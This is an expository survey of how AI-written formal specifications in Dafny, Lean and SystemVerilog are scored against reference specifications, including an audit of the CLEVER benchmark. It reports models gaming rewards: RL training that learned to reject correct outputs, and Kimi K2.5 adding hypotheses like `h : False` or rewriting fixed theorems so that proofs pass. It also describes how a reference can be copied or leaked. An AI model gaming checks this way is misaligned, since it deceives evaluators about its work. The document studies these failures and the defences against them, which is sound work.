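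An answer can earn up to 1 point. It receives 0.05 if it contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it. Only a verified answer can earn the remaining 0.50, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that its specification rejects. For example, rejecting 6 out of 10 adds 0.30 points. Answers with a trivial specification, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, score 0.

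The advantage over a one-way comparison is clearest when the reference is weak. In one example, a method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference requires only that if the answer is true, a matching item exists, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. The researchers compared three specifications:

| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected |
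|---|---|
| Reference: if the answer is true, a match exists | 2 of 8 |
| Trained with a subset reward: also, if the first item matches, the answer is true | 5 of 8 |
| Trained with SpecRL: the answer is true exactly when a match exists | 8 of 8 |

The second specification is already stronger than the reference, so it receives the full subset reward, and there is no training incentive to cover the rest of the list. An equivalence test would be worse here because it would reject the third specification, the only correct and complete one, for differing from the reference.

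To compare the two rewards, Huang and colleagues started from the fine-tuned models released by *Re:Form* and trained each with either their own SpecRL reward or a version of the subset reward. They tested the resulting models on 232 of the chained LeetCode programs. The fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters wrote specifications that rejected 18.2% of the wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% after training with the subset reward and 24.3% after training with SpecRL. SpecRL also did better on the measure that the subset reward targets, producing specifications at least as strong as the reference in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the subset reward and 2.9% for the fine-tuned model.

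The training algorithm, which both projects use, may explain this. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same program, so the model learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. Adding one of several missing clauses to a specification usually doesn't raise its reward under an all-or-nothing comparison, but it may well make the specification reject a few more wrong outputs. However, the result comes from only one group's reimplementation of a rival method, on programs where all the models did badly. Even SpecRL's 7-billion-parameter model produced verified programs in only 10.4% of attempts.

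At 24.3%, the rejection rate is higher than the verification rate, so it must include specifications that Dafny did not verify. The postcondition `false` would score perfectly on it, because it rejects every output, right or wrong. When the researchers removed the verification stage from the reward for a 1.5-billion model, the rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, the highest of any version they compared, and the verification rate fell below that of the fine-tuned model. They do not say whether the model wrote `false` outright, but it had clearly learned to forbid outputs that the program produces. One might have expected this failure from the variant in *Re:Form*. Perhaps it appeared here because SpecRL rewards every additional rejection, so even slightly wrong clauses receive some reward.

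Tests have practical limits too. SpecRL turns each specification into code and runs it to keep scoring fast. In the researchers' comparison, having Dafny prove the results of the same tests took about eight times as long. But some specifications can't run as code, such as those that quantify over infinitely many values. This and related problems excluded 17% of the otherwise suitable training programs. As with VERINA, a wrong specification can also pass because no test exposes its error.

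Both training methods take the given code as correct. One demonstration in *Re:Form* uses a buggy absolute-value method that returns x even when x is negative. The trained model wrote a postcondition that the result must be non-negative, and Dafny rejected the program, which exposed the bug. During training, that answer would have lost the verification reward. The postcondition "the result equals x" would have earned it. Under SpecRL, this postcondition would also have rejected every wrong output, because SpecRL counts an output as wrong only if it differs from what the code returns.

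## The same comparison for mathematical statements and hardware assertions

Researchers who translate mathematics into Lean and engineers who verify circuits also compare generated formal statements with references. People have labelled thousands of pairs of mathematical statements as equivalent or not, so researchers can measure how often a proof-based verdict agrees with human judgement. For circuits, an algorithm can in principle settle every comparison.

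The mathematical task is called *autoformalization*. A model translates a theorem from ordinary language into a formal statement, and an evaluator compares that statement with a reference. The theorem itself does not need a proof.

### Euclid's theorems and an SMT solver

*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LeanEuclid, a benchmark of 173 geometry theorems in Lean, 48 of them from Book I of Euclid's *Elements*. The theorems typically state that, given objects with certain properties, there exist further objects with certain properties. The first theorem states that for any two distinct points a and b, there is a point c whose distance from each equals the distance between a and b.

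The evaluator, E3, tries to prove that the reference implies the generated statement, and the reverse. For each direction, SMT solvers look for a counterexample under the rules of geometry, much as Z3 does for a Dafny lemma. E3 also checks whether the generated statement contradicts itself, because a contradictory statement would imply every reference, as the postcondition "false" does.

To test E3, Murphy and colleagues inspected 86 statements written by GPT-4 and GPT-4V. E3 had proved 16 of them equivalent to their references, and they judged all 16 correct. Three of the other 70 were also equivalent. *Precision*, the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, was 100%. *Recall*, the share of equivalent pairs that the evaluator accepts, was 16 out of 19, or 84%. The sample is small, and 16 correct acceptances are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 17% among accepted pairs.

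E3 can do this partly because its solvers have only a few rules for constructing new points and lines, though they can deduce facts about existing ones. This restriction keeps the search manageable. It also usually prevents the solvers from proving Euclid's theorems outright, which is an advantage.

### Any two true theorems are equivalent

Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, contains proofs of both "5 is a prime number" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A prover can show that the first statement implies the second by ignoring the first and proving the second directly, and it can show the converse in the same way. The two statements are therefore logically equivalent, although they are unrelated in content.

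Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, use this example and point out that the problem gets worse as provers improve, because a stronger prover can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for 104 pairs that an earlier study had labelled equivalent and they had relabelled as different after a review. With two of their four prompts, neither of which told the model to avoid shortcuts, it proved both directions for 43 pairs and 45 pairs respectively. An evaluator that accepted any valid proof would therefore have judged about two in five of the 104 pairs equivalent.

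### BEq and BEq+

The usual remedy is to limit the proofs that the evaluator may use. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEq, which starts from *definitional equality*, Lean's built-in test of whether two expressions become the same when it unfolds definitions and carries out computations. That test alone is too strict, since for a natural number n it identifies n + 0 with n but not 0 + n with n. BEq therefore also allows short proofs.

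To check whether statement A follows from statement B, BEq enters B into Lean as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and looks for a proof of A that uses B. It first tries `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library and the available assumptions for something that closes the goal. If this fails, a language model proposes proofs restricted to eleven tactics: `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`. These can apply a theorem, split a goal into cases, rewrite with an equation or supply an example, but they don't include Lean's powerful simplifiers. BEq then repeats this with A and B exchanged and accepts the pair only if both directions succeed.

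One example is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements contains a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One formalization has the condition `Even (card G)`, and the other requires that `card G` leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 2. Proving the second from the first takes two lines. `exact?` finds the library fact that connects the two ways of writing "even", and `exact` then applies the assumed theorem.

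Experts labelled 200 pairs to test BEq and judged 70 of them equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 and none of the others, so it agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the 200 pairs. The language model DeepSeek-V2.5, used as a judge with a majority vote over 16 answers, accepted 60 of the 70 but also 25 pairs that the experts had judged not equivalent.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced BEq's language model with fixed strategies. The result, BEq+, runs on an ordinary processor and needs no second model. In each direction it tries three things:

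- It runs `exact?` and checks that the proof uses the other statement.
- It matches the conclusions of the two statements with `apply` or `convert`, then tries to derive the assumptions of one from those of the other.
- It first establishes the conclusion of the assumed statement as a fact, then tries to prove the goal from that fact.

BEq+ may finish the second and third strategies with `tauto`, `simp_all_arith!` and `noncomm_ring`. These tactics automate routine logic, arithmetic and algebra, and they are stronger than any on BEq's list.

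This extra automation makes it easier to prove a goal without relying on the other statement. Li and colleagues note that the assumed theorem's name can appear in a proof that doesn't depend on it. They assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to expose such failures, and BEq+ accepted 54, including 13 of the 14 that joined a statement with an unrelated true fact. They chose these pairs to be difficult. The failure rate is much lower on a standard test set, where BEq+ wrongly accepted 10 of 934 pairs.

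Their own method, SemantEq, restricts the steps of the finished proof instead of the tactics. A proof may rearrange the logic of a statement, rewrite part of it with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, change or fill in variables, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping a clause. A program then checks whether the proof object that Lean verifies follows these rules and depends on the other statement. The rules are the same for every prover, so a stronger prover can raise recall without lowering the standard. In the table, the "search" finds its own proofs, and the "audit" checks proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes a separate measurement of BEq from *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025).

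| Method and test | Pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3, geometry | 86 | 100% | 84% |
| BEq, original study | 200 | 100% | 73% |
| BEq in the GTED study, undergraduate exercises | 93 | 100% | 16% |
| BEq in the GTED study, competition problems | 205 | 98% | 47% |
| BEq+, original study | 3,752 | 98% | 48% |
| BEq+, rerun by Li and colleagues | 1,303 | 96% | 62% |
| SemantEq search | 1,303 | 100% | 66% |
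| SemantEq audit | 511 | 100% | 81% |

The rows use different pairs, so small differences between them mean little. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent" before calculating their figures, and they reviewed most of those pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. With the original labels, recall was lower for both methods, at 51% for the SemantEq search and 49% for BEq+, but the ranking was the same.

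When one of these methods accepts an ordinary pair, it is almost always right, but it rejects many equivalent pairs. Recall falls as statements get longer. For BEq+, it was 62.5% when the reference had fewer than 115 characters and 29.6% when it had more than 165. Poiroux and colleagues suggest that long statements contain more logical clauses, which makes equivalence harder to prove. The same may well be true of program specifications. If so, a low equivalence rate on complicated tasks would partly reflect the prover's limits.

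BEq+ can rank systems fairly well even though it misses about half of the correct statements. Across 65 combinations of model and method, the share of statements that BEq+ accepted correlated at 0.974 with the share that people judged correct.

### Why an unknown program changes the problem

Any two true theorems are trivially equivalent, but program specifications mostly avoid this problem because a specification on its own is neither true nor false. Whether "the result is at least as large as every element" holds depends on the program that produced the result. An equivalence proof therefore has to cover every possible program, as in CLEVER's theorem, or every possible output, as in VERINA's implications.

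To prove that every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference, a prover could try the same shortcut and ignore the generated specification. It would then have to prove that *every* program meets the reference, which is false unless the reference requires nothing. The other shortcut is to derive a contradiction from the generated specification, which works only if no program meets it. Shortcuts can prove both directions only if every program meets both specifications or no program meets either (vacuous equivalence).

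For example, a prover that can use every theorem in Mathlib still cannot derive the membership clause from the weaker specification of `Largest`, because that specification allows the result r to be any large enough number, even one that is not in the array.

Some equivalences between specifications depend on a substantial theorem. Suppose a program must return whether a natural number n is the sum of four squares, and the model's specification requires the answer "true" for every n. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is such a sum, so this specification is equivalent to the reference, even if it was based on a misreading of the task. If the two were translations of a mathematical statement, it would be a mistake to accept the model's translation, because it has lost the content of the theorem. Accepting the model's specification of a program is harmless, because the same programs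 are correct under both specifications.

So the restrictions in BEq+ and SemantEq solve a problem that program specifications mostly do not have. An evaluator for program specifications can use the strongest prover available, as long as it also checks that some program meets the specifications and that some program violates them. The restrictions also lower recall, which is another reason to treat the failed BEq+ searches in *Beyond Type-checking* as inconclusive.

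### Assertions about circuits

Engineers describe circuits in languages such as SystemVerilog. A *SystemVerilog assertion* is a formal statement about how a circuit's signals behave over time. Aditi (2026), in *EquivSVA*, a data set of small circuits, gives the example of a timer that counts down from 7 to 0. One of its assertions is

`load |=> (remaining == 3'd7)`

which means that if the signal `load` is on in one clock cycle, the count is 7 in the next. (`3'd7` is the number 7 in three bits.)

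*FVEval* (2024) tests how well language models write such assertions. Its tasks include translating ordinary-language descriptions into assertions, and a commercial verification tool checks whether each result is formally equivalent to a reference. The comparison is the same as for program specifications, except that the statements are about sequences of signals.

The comparison is decidable because circuits have finite memory. The timer stores its count in three bits, so it has at most eight states. An assertion checker also needs to store only a limited amount of information about the past. For the assertion above, it only needs to store whether `load` was on in the previous cycle. To compare two assertions, a tool can combine their checkers into one machine with finitely many states and explore every state the machine can reach. If some sequence of signals satisfies one assertion and violates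 the other, the search finds it. Otherwise, the assertions are equivalent. This also works for assertions about the unlimited future, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because a finite machine with an infinitely long counterexample also has one that ends in a repeating loop.

A tool can therefore always reach an answer in principle, and a negative answer comes with a counterexample. But each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, so the tool may run out of time or space.

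True theorems are trivially equivalent, and the same can happen to assertions if the comparison covers only signals that a correct circuit produces. For example, a correct timer always satisfies both the assertion about `load` and the assertion that the signal `expired` is on exactly when the count is 0, so the two are equivalent on that timer's signals. To tell them apart, the tool has to consider arbitrary sequences of signals, including those that no correct timer would produce. The signals are then left free, like the unknown program in a specification.

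One can also check generated assertions without a reference, by proving that they hold for a given circuit. Aditi checked assertions from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in this way and could prove only 93 of 293. Each intended behaviour had four equivalent circuits written in different styles, and for 14 of 24 behaviours the number of provable assertions depended on which circuit the model was given. Models that infer Dafny specifications from code could have the same weakness, and a similar test with several equivalent programs would reveal it. However, the test reveals little about how strong the assertions are, since an assertion that is always true holds for every circuit.

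### Partial credit for one implication

An evaluator could give partial credit when only one of the two implications holds. Suppose a model writes `load |=> (remaining > 0)` for the timer. There are 16 combinations of `load` in one cycle and the count in the next. The reference allows 9 of them: all eight counts if `load` was off, and only a count of 7 if it was on. The generated assertion allows 15, including those 9, so the reference implies the generated assertion but not the other way round. An assertion that is only too weak seems to deserve more credit than one with the wrong timing.

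In two rounds with GPT-4 on LeanEuclid, E3 rejected 67 statements. It could prove only that the reference implied the generated statement for 31 of them, only the reverse for 15, and neither for 21. More than two thirds of the rejected statements would therefore have received partial credit.

Such a rule needs safeguards. Every reference implies any statement that is always true, so a model could earn partial credit on every task by submitting one without reading the task. The one-way reward in Dafny prevents this by giving no credit for a specification weaker than the reference, but E3's check for contradictions does not.

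E3 also has a finer measure, which matches the variables of the two statements and counts how many individual preconditions and postconditions it can prove. In one round on the *Elements*, E3 rejected 36 statements. Ten of these had the right number and type of variables for the comparison, and for five it could prove more than 90% of the clauses. This partly provides the measure of "almost provable" that Fischer and Snelting lacked. It should carry over easily to program specifications, since their inputs and outputs already correspond.

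The guarantee of an answer does not extend to specifications like the one for `Largest`. The timer has eight states, but `Largest` accepts arrays of any length containing integers of any size, so no tool can try every case. A tool could still check every small input, such as all arrays of at most three elements with values between 0 and 3. This would expose both off-by-one preconditions for `removeElement`, but the verdict would cover only arrays within those limits.

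## Which bad specifications are stopped and which get through

Comparing a generated specification with a reference can reveal only that the two differ. This stops most weak specifications, but not those that share a defect with the reference. A model that can edit the comparison, or has already seen the reference, may not need to write a good specification to pass.

### A missing main requirement

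The election problem mentioned earlier, sample 23 of FVAPPS, shows how little a specification can require while looking respectable. Each voter has a price and a threshold. The candidate can buy a vote at its price, or get it free once the number of other supporters reaches the threshold. The program receives a list of pairs (threshold, price) and must return the smallest sum that wins every vote. Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write property tests for each task and turn them into Lean theorems. This task has four:

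- the cost is at least 0;
- the cost is at most the sum of all the prices;
- if every threshold is 0, the cost is 0;
- for a single voter with threshold 0 and price 5, the cost is 0.

The first theorem holds for every program, because the result is a natural number, and the fourth is a special case of the third. None of the four theorems requires the sum to be large enough to win the election. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all of them, and Thakur and colleagues give a one-line proof of each.

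Serious attempts at this sample did worse than the program that returns 0. Dougherty and Mehta gave one person ten hours, which was enough to write the real function but not to prove any of the theorems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the function but failed to prove the upper bound in 100 rounds. For the program that returns 0, the upper bound follows directly from the fact that no natural number is less than 0.

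The quality checks in FVAPPS remove theorems that are false of a correct program, but they let through theorems that are true of every program. The most carefully filtered part of the data set contains 1,083 of the 4,715 samples. For each of these, a model-written solution passes some unit tests, and random testing finds no case where that solution violates the theorems.

A comparison with a good reference would stop this specification. Suppose a model submits the four theorems and the reference requires the true minimum. If there are two voters, each with threshold 1 and price 5, buying one vote wins the other, so the reference allows only 5, while the four theorems allow anything from 0 to 10. The output 0 therefore refutes P ∧ Q̂ → Q, and both the one-way and the two-way test reject the specification. They would also reject the weak specifications in Re:Form and any other postcondition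 that omits something the reference requires.

An evaluator can also check each requirement separately. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), people list a task's requirements in advance, and an automatic procedure checks which ones the generated clauses imply. The postcondition "false" would imply every requirement, so the benchmark counts a task as solved only if the generated code also verifies against the same specification.

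### A precondition that excludes the inputs

*Beyond Type-checking* includes a small experiment on handwritten specifications. The task is to return any integer y greater than a given integer x. The required inputs are −1, 0 and 1. For each, the experiment uses x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs and x and x − 1 as wrong ones.

The table lists the researchers' scores for seven of their eight specifications. The eighth has x < y in place of y > x and scores the same. The last two columns follow from the implications derived earlier, with the first row as the reference.

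| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted | One-way test | Two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% | accepts | accepts |
| true | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% | rejects | rejects |
| true | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | accepts | rejects |
| true | true | no result | no result | 100% | rejects | rejects |
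| true | false | 0% | 100% | 100% | accepts | rejects |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% | rejects | rejects |
| false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% | rejects | rejects |

The specification in the last row has a perfect score on the postcondition tests, yet every program meets it because its precondition accepts no input. The postcondition tests don't detect this because they evaluate only the postcondition. *Required-input recall*, the share of required inputs that the generated precondition accepts, detects it.

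Required-input recall checks P → P̂ by testing inputs. Here the input 0 refutes the implication, since P(0) is true and P̂(0) is false. VERINA's check of precondition soundness also tries valid inputs, so its full score would not have this gap, which comes from scoring postconditions alone.

Contradictory preconditions can arise by accident, even though few models would write "false" as a precondition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example from an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of mathematical problems in Lean. The statement assumed that no number below N was a period of some object W, but the definition of "period" made this impossible. The assumptions contradicted each other, so the theorem had a trivial proof whatever its conclusion.

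*Beyond Type-checking* does not measure how often models write preconditions that exclude required inputs. Such preconditions are probably uncommon on simple tasks, since very few of o3's preconditions were unsound in VERINA's tests.

### Specifications that restate the code

In CLEVER's addition problem, the generated specification restates the code, `x + y`, and both kinds of comparison accept it.

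This verdict seems right, because the equivalence proof shows that exactly the same programs meet the generated specification and the reference, however the model arrived at its version. The copying does make the proof that the program meets the model's own specification worthless, since that proof would succeed even if the code were wrong. For the buggy absolute-value method described earlier, the postcondition "the result equals x" would fail at x = −3 against a reference written from the task description, but it might pass against one inferred from the same code.

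When a task has several correct answers, the one-way and two-way tests disagree about specifications that restate the code. A model that copied a program that adds 1 would produce y = x + 1, which is one of the rows in the table. A one-way test accepts this specification, and any program that meets it is correct. A two-way test rejects it because it forbids y = x + 2, which is also correct. If people used the specification later, it would rule out a correct replacement for the program.

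Without using a reference specification, some benchmark builders check for specifications that just restate the code. *P³* (2026) takes tasks from existing software libraries and has a language model review the Lean specifications. One review rule is that trivial tactics such as `rfl` should not be able to prove them. `rfl` proves definitional equalities, so it would prove the addition specification `implementation x y = x + y`. The rule would flag that specification, although there is hardly a plainer way to state what addition should do.

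### The same mistake on both sides

No comparison can detect an error that both specifications share. Sosso and colleagues found three clear cases in CLEVER.

Problem 97 asks for the product of the last digits of two integers. The reference does not remove the minus sign before taking a digit. In Lean, the remainder of −13 divided by 10 is 7, so the reference uses 7 where the last digit is 3. GPT-5.4's specification had the same mistake, and Lean accepted the proof that it was equivalent to the reference. Problem 20 asks for the two closest numbers in a list. The reference considers only distinct values, so it misses a number that occurs twice, and Kimi K2.5 reproduced the error. Problem 95 asks whether the keys of a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. In both the reference and one of GPT-5.4's specifications, a digit wrongly passes both checks. The task's test cases exposed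 the error when GPT-5.4 tried again with access to them.

The two specifications can also share a component. CLEVER supplies a helper function for problem 160, which evaluates arithmetic expressions, and the helper returns no value on division by zero. Claude and Kimi both used this helper in their specifications. The equivalence proofs succeeded, but they don't show whether the helper is correct.

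Such passes were rare in the audit. Its seven runs of specification writing, three with Claude and two with each of the other models, produced 307 accepted specifications. Only seven of these involved a flawed reference or helper: the three shared errors, the two specifications that relied on the helper, and two vacuous equivalences.

One reason may be that people and models made different mistakes. The human-written references mostly contained slips in Lean notation, such as missing parentheses, while the errors in Claude's specifications were mostly missing or misunderstood requirements. A second writer is unlikely to omit the same parentheses. The overlap in errors could well be larger when a language model writes the references, as in Re:Form, because two models may misunderstand a task in the same way.

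### Vacuous equivalence

CLEVER's theorem has the form

for every program f, (S(f, x) for every x) ↔ (Ŝ(f, x) for every x),

where S is the reference and Ŝ the generated specification. If no program meets the reference on all inputs, the left side is false for every f. If no program meets the generated specification either, the right side is also false for every f. "False if and only if false" is true, so the theorem holds.

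A reference specification can rule out every output for an invalid input. In problem 67, the program receives a string such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits, and must return how many are mangoes. With a total of 19, the answer is 8. The reference requires two numbers a and b such that the string reads "a apples and b oranges" and a + b equals the total minus the result. No such numbers exist for the string "hello", so the reference allows no output for it.

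Another specification might also require the string to have this form, but require the result to be the number of apples. It too allows no output on "hello", so the two are equivalent by CLEVER's theorem, even though one requires 8 on the first string and the other requires 5. A one-way test in the same whole-program form would also accept this specification.

Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind, on problems 67 and 160, in a run where it wrote several candidate specifications for each task. In problem 160, the impossible inputs are those that cause a division by zero. Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs: a pointwise statement and a witness program for each specification.

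A *pointwise* statement would require S(f, x) ↔ Ŝ(f, x) on each input. This stops the specification that counts apples, because it differs from the reference on "5 apples and 6 oranges". But both are false on "hello". A specification that matches the reference on well-formed strings and is impossible to satisfy on all others would pass, as would an exact copy of the reference, even though no program can meet either. The pointwise statement prevents one impossible input from hiding differences on other inputs, but it doesn't detect the impossible input itself. It would also reject some good specifications, such as the Fibonacci recurrence discussed earlier.

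A *witness* is a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Sosso and colleagues suggest one for each specification, but a two-way test needs only one. If a program g meets the reference specification and the two specifications are equivalent, then g also meets the generated one, so both are satisfiable. Benchmark developers could supply this witness once, before testing any model.

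For specifications that refer to f only through f(x), the witness also makes whole-program equivalence as strict as pointwise equivalence, as shown earlier. Specifications like the Fibonacci recurrence remain acceptable, so the witness looks like the better repair. In a one-way test, the witness has to meet the generated specification, to exclude the postcondition "false".

CLEVER's fourth step already requires a witness for the reference, but a witness doesn't show that the reference is right. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the entries that the audit had classed as flawed.

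A witness may be missing only because nobody has found one. In Problem 39, the program must return the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence. It can do this for every n only if there are infinitely many such primes, and Thakur and colleagues note that no proof of this was known.

One response is to look also for a proof that the specification is unsatisfiable. *WybeCoder* let agents working on VERINA prove this instead of writing a program, without telling them which was possible. Every model tested found such proofs for 12 specifications, except Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which found them for 11. *P³* uses a method that takes less work. It runs a program from the original library on its test cases and checks whether the specification accepts the results. This would expose a specification that is impossible to satisfy on ordinary inputs, but it would miss problem 67 unless one of the tests used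 a malformed string.

### Edits to the theorem

A model can succeed without a good specification if it can change what it has to prove. In the early runs of the audit, Kimi K2.5 added hypotheses to theorems and rewrote specifications that were supposed to stay fixed.

Either kind of edit can make the comparison meaningless. Adding the hypothesis `h : False`, for example, makes the equivalence theorem provable in one step, and Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof because the altered theorem is true. If the model replaces the reference with a copy of its own specification, the equivalence is equally easy to prove. Some of Kimi's edits may have been attempts to repair the task, since several references lack a precondition, but they have the same effect on the score.

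Sosso and colleagues responded with three automatic checks on Kimi's files:

- The tags that mark the sections of the file must all be present.
- The fixed sections must be unchanged, with no new axioms and no second declaration of a fixed name.
- The model's final report must be one of the permitted status words.

If the fixed text had changed, the software restored it, explained the violation to the model and let it continue. After three unsuccessful corrections, the attempt counted as a failure.

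It is safer to check the proof in a file that the model could never edit. CLEVER's testing software partly does this by copying the model's sections into a new script. But those sections come before the theorem, and Lean lets users define their own notation, so the model could change the theorem's meaning without changing its text. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a system for finding Lean proofs, therefore compares both the theorem's declaration and its *elaborated type* with the originals. The elaborated type is Lean's internal form of the statement after it has resolved all names and notation. In a comparison of specifications, the definitions behind those names need the same protection, because the theorem refers to the reference specification by name.

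Any way of proving "false" also proves every equivalence, so the evaluator must also restrict what the proof can use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several loopholes. One is an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Another is the tactic `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of "false". Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug also let the tactic `apply?` report success when the kernel had not checked any finished theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. VERINA's standard environment uses Lean 4.18, so an evaluator there should check that the theorem exists and which axioms it uses, rather than rely on the absence of an error message.

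A tool called comparator now automates much of this by permitting only a conservative set of axioms and disallowing `native_decide`. Lean's benchmark for formal mathematics, Lean Eval, keeps the problem statements in separate trusted files and counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission.

When the model writes one of the two specifications, the evaluator cannot put that specification in a trusted file before the test begins. It can instead save the specification there as soon as the model finishes writing it, and accept only a proof from then on.

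### Secrecy before and after publication

Fixing the generated specification at that moment also protects the secrecy of the reference. If the model could still revise its own version once it had seen the reference for the equivalence proof, it could replace it with the following:

```
def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  problem_spec impl x y
```

This is equivalent to the reference by definition, and the proof takes one line. It would pass a one-way test, a two-way test, a pointwise comparison and any check for a witness, but passing would not show whether the model understood the task.

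The model can do this without reading the reference, because CLEVER uses the name `problem_spec` for every task. Lean must therefore first compile the generated specification in a file that doesn't contain the reference, so that the name is undefined. In the audit, each step began with a fresh agent and a file containing only the relevant parts of the task. The agent that wrote the specification had no access to the reference, and the agent that proved the equivalence was not supposed to change the specification.

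Information can still leak indirectly. In the audit's second run, models received general advice on writing specifications. A Claude instance had drawn this advice from the records of Claude's first run, which included attempts to prove equivalence with the references. The researchers removed examples specific to the benchmark. Claude's accepted specifications fell from 59 to 56, so the advice did not help it match the references. GPT-5.4's rose from 49 to 56 and Kimi's from 34 to 42, but models also received test cases in this run, which may explain the improvement.

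Publishing the references is a bigger problem, because a model may have seen them in training or be able to look them up during the test. CLEVER's references have been online since February 2025, before the release of the three models in the audit.

Sosso and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their findings. Besides the references, CLEVER published complete correctness proofs for only four problems and no equivalence proofs, so the models had few proofs to remember. A model that had memorised a reference would also tend to reproduce it, including its mistakes, which would make the equivalence proof trivial. Instead, the models mostly wrote different specifications and gave specific arguments that the reference was wrong.

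Shared errors provide a rough check on whether the models copied the references from memory. In the six main runs, three models each made two attempts at each of 80 tasks with flawed references, for 480 attempts in all. Only three attempts ended with an accepted specification that reproduced the flaw. We would expect many more if the models had often copied the references.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024 is earlier than CLEVER's publication. On a random sample of 16 tasks, it identified seven of the nine flawed references and did not wrongly flag any of the other seven. This supports the claim that the flaws are real. The test is less informative about the scores. GPT-5.1 completed 31 of 80 proof tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 52, but the gap could come from GPT-5.4's greater ability, its exposure to the benchmark or both. Sosso and colleagues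 acknowledge that exposure could have raised the number of accepted specifications.

To avoid adding to the problem, they withheld the generated specifications and proofs from their public records and published a cryptographic fingerprint of each file instead. Anyone who later obtains a file can use the fingerprint to check that it hasn't been changed. An evaluator could use the same method to show that a model's specification was final before the reference was revealed.

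Mistakes in the references make copying easier to detect, but that evidence will disappear as the maintainers correct the mistakes. A correct reference that a model has memorised looks the same as a good specification that it has derived, and every comparison described here would accept both. Telling them apart will require unpublished references.

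## When the reference is wrong or the task has several readings

A comparison with a reference counts every disagreement against the model, which is usually unfair on CLEVER. In the 2026 audit by Sosso and colleagues, 98 of the specifications from Claude Opus 4.6's first attempt at all 161 problems differed from the reference, but only ten of them contained a mistake by Claude. For the other 88, either the reference was wrong or both specifications were reasonable readings of the description.

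### How the audit reached its verdicts

The audit used three agent systems: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. All three could compile Lean files, read the error messages and search Mathlib. Each had one attempt at every task in each run.

CLEVER's own software records only whether Lean accepted the equivalence proof. The audit also asked the agent that attempted the proof to explain a failure by reporting one of four results:

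- *OK*: the proof is complete.
- *FAIL*: the agent could not finish the proof.
- *MISMATCH*: no proof exists because the specifications differ, but both are valid readings of the description.
- *ISSUE*: no proof exists because at least one specification contradicts the description or the test cases.

For the last two, the agent had to give a rigorous argument, typically a counterexample. Claude then analysed these reports to determine which specification was wrong or, for a mismatch, which was stronger.

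There were three prompts for the agent writing the specification. The *simple* prompt contained only the task description. The *guided* prompt added test cases, advice on writing specifications and examples of the program's use. The third, which only Claude received, asked for several specifications of the same task.

Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's runs into one verdict per problem. If any run exposed an error in the reference, that outweighed a successful proof in another run.

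| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 80 |
| The reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| The reference is sound, and Claude matched it at least once | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but Claude only produced other readings | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

The auditors then sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, with an explanation for each problem, and the creators accepted all of them. This is good evidence that the errors are real, since the creators know what they meant to write and had some reason to defend it. But the creators reviewed only the problems the audit had flagged, so the rest could contain more errors.

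The reports from GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which played no part in the verdicts, give some idea of how many errors Claude may have missed. Between them, the two models found fault with 77 of the 81 defective entries and only eight of the other 80. Five of those eight are among the 13 problems with several readings. If Claude had missed many errors, the other models should have found a fair number of them, though all three may miss the same ones.

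### Valid and accepted specifications

Sosso and colleagues call a specification *valid* if the agent comparing it with the reference found no fault in it, and *accepted* if the agent also proved it equivalent to the reference, which is CLEVER's criterion.

| Model | Simple prompt: valid | Simple prompt: accepted | Guided prompt: valid | Guided prompt: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 59 | 157 | 56 |
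| GPT-5.4 | 136 | 49 | 140 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 | 34 | 123 | 42 |

In Claude's first run, 88 specifications were valid but not accepted. The reference was wrong for 66 of them, and the other 22 were mismatches. Claude ran out of time on only four problems, so difficult proofs account for little of the gap between valid and accepted specifications.

The guided prompt was meant to show the models which reading of the task the reference followed. With it, Claude made 2 mistakes of its own instead of 10, but its mismatches with the references rose from 22 to 31.

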